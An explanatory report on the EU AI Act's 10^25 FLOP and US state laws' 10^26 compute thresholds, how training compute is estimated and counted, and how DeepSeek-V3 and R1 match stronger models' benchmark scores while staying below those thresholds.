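# Highly capable AI models trained below the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds

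## The two thresholds and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) pose systemic risk, and it attaches extra duties to them. Laws on "frontier" models passed in California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

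Both thresholds use training compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists. The proxy works as long as strong models need a great deal of compute. Since the end of 2024, however, several developers, the best known being the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released models that score about as well as models above a threshold but were trained with less compute than that threshold, according to published figures. The number of such models depends partly on training efficiency and partly on what counts as training and how much developers disclose.

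### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A large language model is in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, and the training program compares them with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, which uses trillions of tokens of general data. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or a second model grades them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers with good grades more likely.

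For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its prediction (the forward pass). That makes two operations. Working back from the error to a correction for every parameter (the backward pass) costs about twice as much, so four more. The sum gives the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

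Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US state threshold. The approximation leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a long text to one another, which is a small share of the total in a large model.

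A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 70% more.

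The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them, leaving most parameters unused for that token. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion total parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Using total parameters by mistake would give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The European Commission does state the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models. Its general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations per pass, so unused parameters don't add to the result.

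One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. The European Commission applies this method to an image model whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 FLOP. The assumed utilisation is the weak point of this estimate, since the result would be two-fifths lower if the chips had achieved 30%.

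### The EU rule and the duties on either side of it

The AI Act has an outer boundary well below 10^25. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, regards a model as general-purpose when its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model is, roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has to:

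- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act still applies to anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is established, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

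A provider that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, and takes no payment for the model, is exempt from both documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly: a licence limited to research, or one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption ends when a model falls into the systemic-risk class. A provider may therefore need only those two documents for a qualifying open model below 10^25 FLOP, but above that threshold it has all the original duties plus the additional ones for systemic-risk models.

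Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties apply throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins when the large pretraining run starts.

Under Article 51(1), a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(2), the Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, whatever its training compute. Training compute just under 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless, but it doesn't oblige the provider to notify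 the Commission either.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they should keep tracking the total during and after training. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

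With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit achieved or forecast benchmark results, ideally with details of architecture, data and training methods. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, a standard that rises as the field advances, and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Arguing that safeguards have reduced the model's risks will fail, because in the Commission's view a model still poses the risks its provider has mitigated. The provider's duties apply until the Commission accepts its argument.

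The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission says its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its own enforcement on them. The guidelines were written for the Act as it stood in July 2025. The EU amended the Act a year later, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, to make it simpler for companies and authorities to implement.

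### The three state laws

California was the first state to regulate frontier models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The statute defines a frontier model as one that was trained on broad data, is designed for general output, and took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A person who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer under the statute.

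A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue affects the developer's duties but not whether a model is a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear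 weapon, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The large developers have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally.

Under these two tests, even a company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under SB 53 if its largest training run took 9 × 10^25 operations, while a start-up that passes 10^26 must meet the lighter set of requirements. For models below the threshold, the statute only encourages voluntary reporting of critical incidents.

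New York's law is now almost the same as California's. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026 and it passed the second chamber in March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The governor signed it on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaces the old article with one whose definition of a frontier model matches California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also drops the old law's test for whether a model's compute cost exceeded $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final version conforms to California's on which models it covers. According to Morrison Foerster's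 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also added the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Some differences remain. In New York, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement on its ownership and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

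Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent third-party audits. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same 10^26 definition and $500 million test. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must have a published framework and undergo a yearly audit from 1 January 2028.

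California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and SB 315 takes effect the same day, so only California's law will be in force in December 2026. Congress could still override all three. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a draft of a single national framework, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. As a draft, it displaces no state law, and Jung thinks federal preemption will need a bipartisan compromise.

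### What each law counts as training

The formula above covers a training run, but developing a modern model can also involve synthetic data, several rounds of post-training, and false starts. The Commission's guidelines address much of this in detail. The three state laws share a single sentence on the subject, which includes in the total the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

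| Compute spent on | EU threshold (Commission guidelines) | US state threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | no mention by name; parameter updates count | counts, by name |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | counts | no mention |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | need not count | no mention |
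| Training the parent model used in distillation | need not count | no mention |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | need not count | no mention |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | need not count | no mention |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | need not count | no mention |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | no mention |

The European column follows from a general rule. Recital 111 of the Act counts all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission concludes that a provider should count all compute that contributed to those capabilities, and in any event all compute that directly updates the parameters. (For the lower boundary of 10^23, only the compute that updates parameters counts.) An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, so switching to cheaper low-precision arithmetic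 saves a developer time and money but does not reduce its compute total.

The Commission's guidelines never mention reinforcement learning by name, but it fits their general rule reasonably well. The compute used to update the model clearly counts. The compute used to generate the answers that the grader scores, often the larger share, should count too, because those answers contribute to the model's capabilities just as synthetic data does. A developer would have some room to dispute this, since the wording is general. Training the grader is exempt because the Commission lists reward models among the auxiliary models. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning but don't specify which parts of the process it includes.

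Neither the guidelines nor the state statutes address abandoned training runs. The closest European provision exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it, such as exploratory research leading to a better training method. A failed run whose parameters are discarded closely resembles this case. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the parameters, however, the earlier compute contributes to the final model and should count. If the exemption covers discarded runs, a developer that scraps three runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and then trains a model from scratch with 8 × 10^24 would report only 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, despite using 2.3 × 10^25 in total. By contrast, the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data does count. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because finding the ten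 required generating the rest.

The treatment of distillation probably matters most for capable models with small compute budgets. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the EU, the student's provider may leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs unless those outputs are publicly accessible. For a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, generating a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP (two operations per parameter per token), or 2% of the EU threshold. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much compute.

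New York's original RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it used, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The 2026 amendment repealed that definition along with the rest of the old article. The definitions in the New York State Senate text that replaced it contain no clause on distillation, and neither California's law nor Illinois' has one.

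Under a European Commission rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is not. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train any parameters a developer starts from, so a model's total should include compute used by other companies. For example, a firm that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^24 passes the one-third mark, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold.

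SB 53 contains no such fraction. It counts all later fine-tuning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", a phrase broad enough to include another developer's model. Under that rule alone, any lightly fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 operations would be a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer is narrower, because it refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". This suggests that the law doesn't cover a company that uses little compute to fine-tune another developer's model, though a court could read the two definitions together in more than one way. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain its own model and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning clearly has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

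The 30% in the last row of the table is a margin for estimation error. A provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and it should document its assumptions. A reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was the strongest model on the market. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10^25 threshold was therefore about half the estimate for the leading model and far above the compute used for its predecessors. For GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3 ×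 10^23 FLOP. The EU threshold thus covered the frontier models of 2023 and excluded nearly all others.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set the American threshold. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than any model known at the time had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three state laws still use the number and even the phrase. The California legislature explained in its findings (AGORA copy) that it wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a reason to set the threshold high. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and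 that this may call for further legislation.

According to the European Commission, lawmakers chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily, even before training. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The statute requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on advance notice and fairly well on simplicity, but badly on verification, because outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes.

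Neither threshold adjusts automatically. The Commission may change the European one by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, while in California the department can only recommend a change to the legislature. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP so far, and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

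### Measuring capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

To say that a model below a threshold matches one above it, one needs a common measure of results. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) serve poorly over several years, because strong models reach the top of the old ones and weak models score close to zero on the new ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

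score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is one half. Epoch AI fits all these quantities together, so two models that share no benchmark can still receive comparable scores, provided other models link their tests. The units are a convention: Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, 150. Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the estimate could shift given the limited set of results behind it, and the range tends to be wide for a model with few published results. If one model scores 140 and another 142, and each interval extends three points either way, the index gives no good ground for ranking them. A gap of ten points with the same intervals would.

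## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: training compute and performance

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general language model, and R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model (V3 before post-training), so the two share an architecture and nearly all of their training compute. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, and DeepSeek has published enough about their training for outsiders to work out the compute in two ways.

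### V3's compute from parameters and tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and went through 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The standard approximation then gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the US state threshold. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. V3 is below 10^25 only because it is a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. In each of 58 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 sub-networks for each token, and one more sub-network processes every token.

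Outsiders can check the parameter counts using the configuration file that comes with the model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* does this and finds 653 billion parameters in the 256 selectable sub-networks alone, which is consistent with the total of 671 billion.

Outsiders cannot check the token count directly because DeepSeek has not released the training text, but the error would have to be large to change V3's legal status. With 37 billion active parameters, a model reaches 10^25 FLOP after 45 trillion tokens, three times the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reports. Epoch AI considers the reported figure reasonable for a model of this scale, and Meta used slightly more tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a general cost model whose results are close to DeepSeek's figures. Using the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter,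 it predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million hours of chip time for a model like V3.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining text consisted of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Because those answers were publicly accessible, the Commission's guidelines do not require DeepSeek to count the compute that produced them in the training total.

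### V3's compute from GPU-hours

The hardware method multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 processor with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or 180,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.664 million GPU-hours, which is the pretraining figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

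The report does not give a utilisation, but one can work backwards to it from the first estimate:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second

An H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips would have run at about 35% of their peak. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining when it converts compute into money, so the implied speed is high but plausible.

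The two methods have to agree here, because the 343 trillion came from dividing the first estimate by the hours. Their agreement can show only that the reported hours and tokens don't contradict each other. The training speed DeepSeek measured on the cluster provides a better check. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) compared two ways of wiring the 2,048 chips together and recorded about 273 billion tokens a day with either. At that rate, the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, the same as the earlier figure.

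Their speeds in FLOP per second, however, are higher than 343 trillion because they include attention, the computation between tokens that the standard approximation leaves out. Attention is not negligible for V3, and developers count it in different ways. Each token needs to be compared only with the tokens before it, so an efficient program skips half of the possible pairs. Some developers count only the pairs the program computes, while others count all possible pairs.

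| What one counts | FLOP per token | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Pretraining total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 222 billion | 343 | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 385 | 39% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and attention to all tokens | 280 billion | 432 | 44% | 4.1 × 10^24 |

Zhao and colleagues give the 250 billion figure and the speeds and shares in the lower two rows; the totals follow by multiplication. The middle row is probably closest to the number of operations the chips carried out. The differing figures of 3.3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 therefore don't reflect a dispute about the facts, and 3.7 × 10^24 is within the Commission's 30% tolerance of both.

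Utilisation figures also differ because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the same chip processes faster than higher-precision ones. Epoch AI divides by an 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP per second and gets a utilisation of only 23%. The number of operations is the same whichever peak is used.

Epoch AI attributes the low percentage to the difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models efficiently. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so the cluster has to send a copy of each token's data to eight places in every layer and then collect the results. Just sending the data out once for every token in the training set would have kept the cluster's network busy for more than eleven days, on a pessimistic assumption about which links carry the traffic. Collecting the results and repeating the exchange in the backward pass multiplies this several times. DeepSeek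 had to run most of this communication at the same time as computation and favour sub-networks on nearby chips. On this view, V3 took surprisingly many GPU-hours rather than surprisingly few.

DeepSeek's reported total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, which includes the later training stages, also puts an upper limit on the model's training compute. To carry out 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average nearly 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than its 16-bit peak and well over twice the speed DeepSeek measured. If the reported hours are right, V3 is below the EU threshold under any reasonable assumption about utilisation.

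### What reinforcement learning added to R1

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program graded them, for instance by comparing a final mathematics answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above their group's average and less likely to produce the others. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 of these steps, each with 32 questions. During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

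R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the base model for R1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. The revised R1 paper includes the chip time for all of this training, which DeepSeek had not disclosed when it released the model. The last column of the table converts chip time to FLOP at the speed of V3's pretraining, 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip.

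| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | FLOP at pretraining speed |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Sum | 2,930,000 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The three R1 stages took 147,000 GPU-hours, 5.5% of the pretraining total. Their share of FLOP is almost certainly smaller, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend most of their time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves much of their computing capacity unused. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At those rates, 147,000 GPU-hours come to between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining. The legal result is the same whether or not R1-Zero's training is counted. Arguably it should not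 be, since R1 does not contain R1-Zero's parameters and learned only from some of its outputs.

Epoch AI had made a higher estimate in January 2025, putting R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek had not yet said how many answers the model wrote per step, so Epoch AI used 65,536, the figure from an older DeepSeek project, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in the calculation. The actual number was 512. With the published settings and Epoch AI's assumption of 4,000 tokens per answer, the same formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is probably too low, because it implies that the chips ran at 2% of their peak, and because DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in training. But even ten times as much compute would be only 2% of what V3's pretraining used.

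A few per cent more compute turned a model that solved one AIME problem in six into one that solved more than three in four. Fine-tuning counts towards the EU total, a reading that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) shares, but such a small addition hardly affects whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Under the rule on modified models, a different company that had downloaded V3's base and trained it in the same way would not have become the provider of a new model, because it would have used far less than one third of the original compute.

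Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for all of R1's training. This equals V3's 3.3 × 10^24 plus the early, overly high figure for reinforcement learning, though counting attention gives nearly the same total. The newsletter compares it with 4 × 10^25 for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in full in December 2024. The o1 figure is less reliable because OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training data. Epoch AI calls it a "speculative guesstimate" and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If the guess is four times too high, o1 is at the EU threshold rather than above it, and R1 used two-fifths as much compute as o1 rather than a tenth.

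### The $5.6 million figure

Most people heard about V3's efficiency through its reported training cost, which many doubted. That cost, $5.576 million, is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1's additional stages cost $294,000 on the same assumption. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the V3 figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

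Critics raised two objections to the figure. The first was that DeepSeek had misreported its chip time, perhaps because it used more or better chips than it admitted. They thought V3 was too good for the reported compute. Llama 3 70B, for example, took about twice as much and does considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and attributed the difference to better methods in a newer model. It thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model with this architecture. The arithmetic above supports this, since the parameters, tokens, hours and measured speeds are consistent with one another. However, nearly all of these figures come from DeepSeek, and no outsider has audited the cluster's records.

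The other objection is that the GPU hours, even if accurate, don't represent what V3 cost. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an analysis by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, that puts the total cost much higher than $5.5 million. This is surely right, because a company can't produce such a model without many smaller runs to find out what works, and Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Even the cost of V3's final run is uncertain, since the same hours cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range Epoch AI uses.

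The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't depend on rent or salaries, so none of this changes it. But the objection about experiments also applies to compute. If DeepSeek's experiments for V3 used twice as many operations as the final run, the total would be about 10^25 FLOP. The experiments would have taken about 5.4 million GPU-hours, or almost four months on the same 2,048 chips. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much compute they used, but an amount of that order is quite possible for a company developing a new architecture. V3 may therefore be below the EU threshold only because the Commission decided that exploratory research need not count. Either way, V3 would remain far below the US state threshold.

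### R1 and o1 on the same benchmarks

DeepSeek compared its models with OpenAI's when it released R1. The table gives scores from Guo and colleagues for two pairs of models: V3 and GPT-4o, which answer without long reasoning, and R1 and o1, which are reasoning models. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, both OpenAI models took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Benchmark | V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | R1 | o1 |
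|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % | 39.2 | 9.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems), % | 90.2 | 74.6 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), % | 59.1 | 49.9 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 759 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), % | 42.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing), % | 49.6 | 16.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
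| SimpleQA (short factual questions), % | 24.9 | 38.2 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

In mathematics R1 and o1 are level. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. On GPQA Diamond o1 is ahead by 4.2 points, which the paper marks as statistically significant. It is further ahead on code editing, and on SimpleQA the gap is 17 points. V3 also trails GPT-4o on SimpleQA, although it beats it on everything else in the table. (On a Chinese version of SimpleQA V3 does better than GPT-4o, so the weakness concerns English-language facts.)

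Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both R1 and o1, and o1 scored higher on six. Two of those six are the rating and the percentile from the same Codeforces contests, so it is fairer to count them once, which leaves each model ahead on five.

The scores in the table are the developers' own, which limits how far they can be trusted. DeepSeek had difficulty reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and test conditions may therefore differ. Developers also choose which benchmarks to show, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall than the table suggests. A model may also have seen the test questions during training. V3's training text runs to July 2024, after the AIME in the table. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledges that this does not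 catch paraphrases.

Two other results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for R1's scores. R1 solved 78.8% of the problems in a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the training text was collected, about the same as its AIME score. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, after a correction for style and length.

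### V3 and R1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that combines many benchmarks gives a developer less room to choose which benchmarks to report. The scores below come from one edition of Epoch AI's index, which includes models up to December 2025. The V3 entry is for a March 2025 update, in which DeepSeek revised the post-training. The compute column repeats the figures above and, for Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation from Meta's published inputs.

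| Model | ECI | Interval | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 127.7 | 114.7–131.0 | 3.8 × 10^25 | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.5 | 131.6–139.2 | 3.3 × 10^24 or slightly more | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 | not published | no |
| Grok 3 | 138.7 | 134.5–140.6 | about 4.6 × 10^26 (estimate) | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | 135.2–141.2 | about 4 × 10^24 | yes |
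| o1 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | about 4 × 10^25 (speculative) | yes |

The comparison between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is the cleanest of these. Neither is a reasoning model, and both developers published the inputs for the compute calculation. V3 scores almost nine points higher with less than a tenth of the compute, and the intervals do not overlap. V3 was released eight months later, and some of its lead reflects what the field learned in that time. This does not weaken the result as evidence about a fixed threshold, which counts a FLOP the same in 2025 as in 2024.

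V3 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, are indistinguishable on the index. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but it presented the model as its largest so far, and GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 therefore matches a model that is very likely above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it is unknown whether that model is also above the US state threshold of 10^26.

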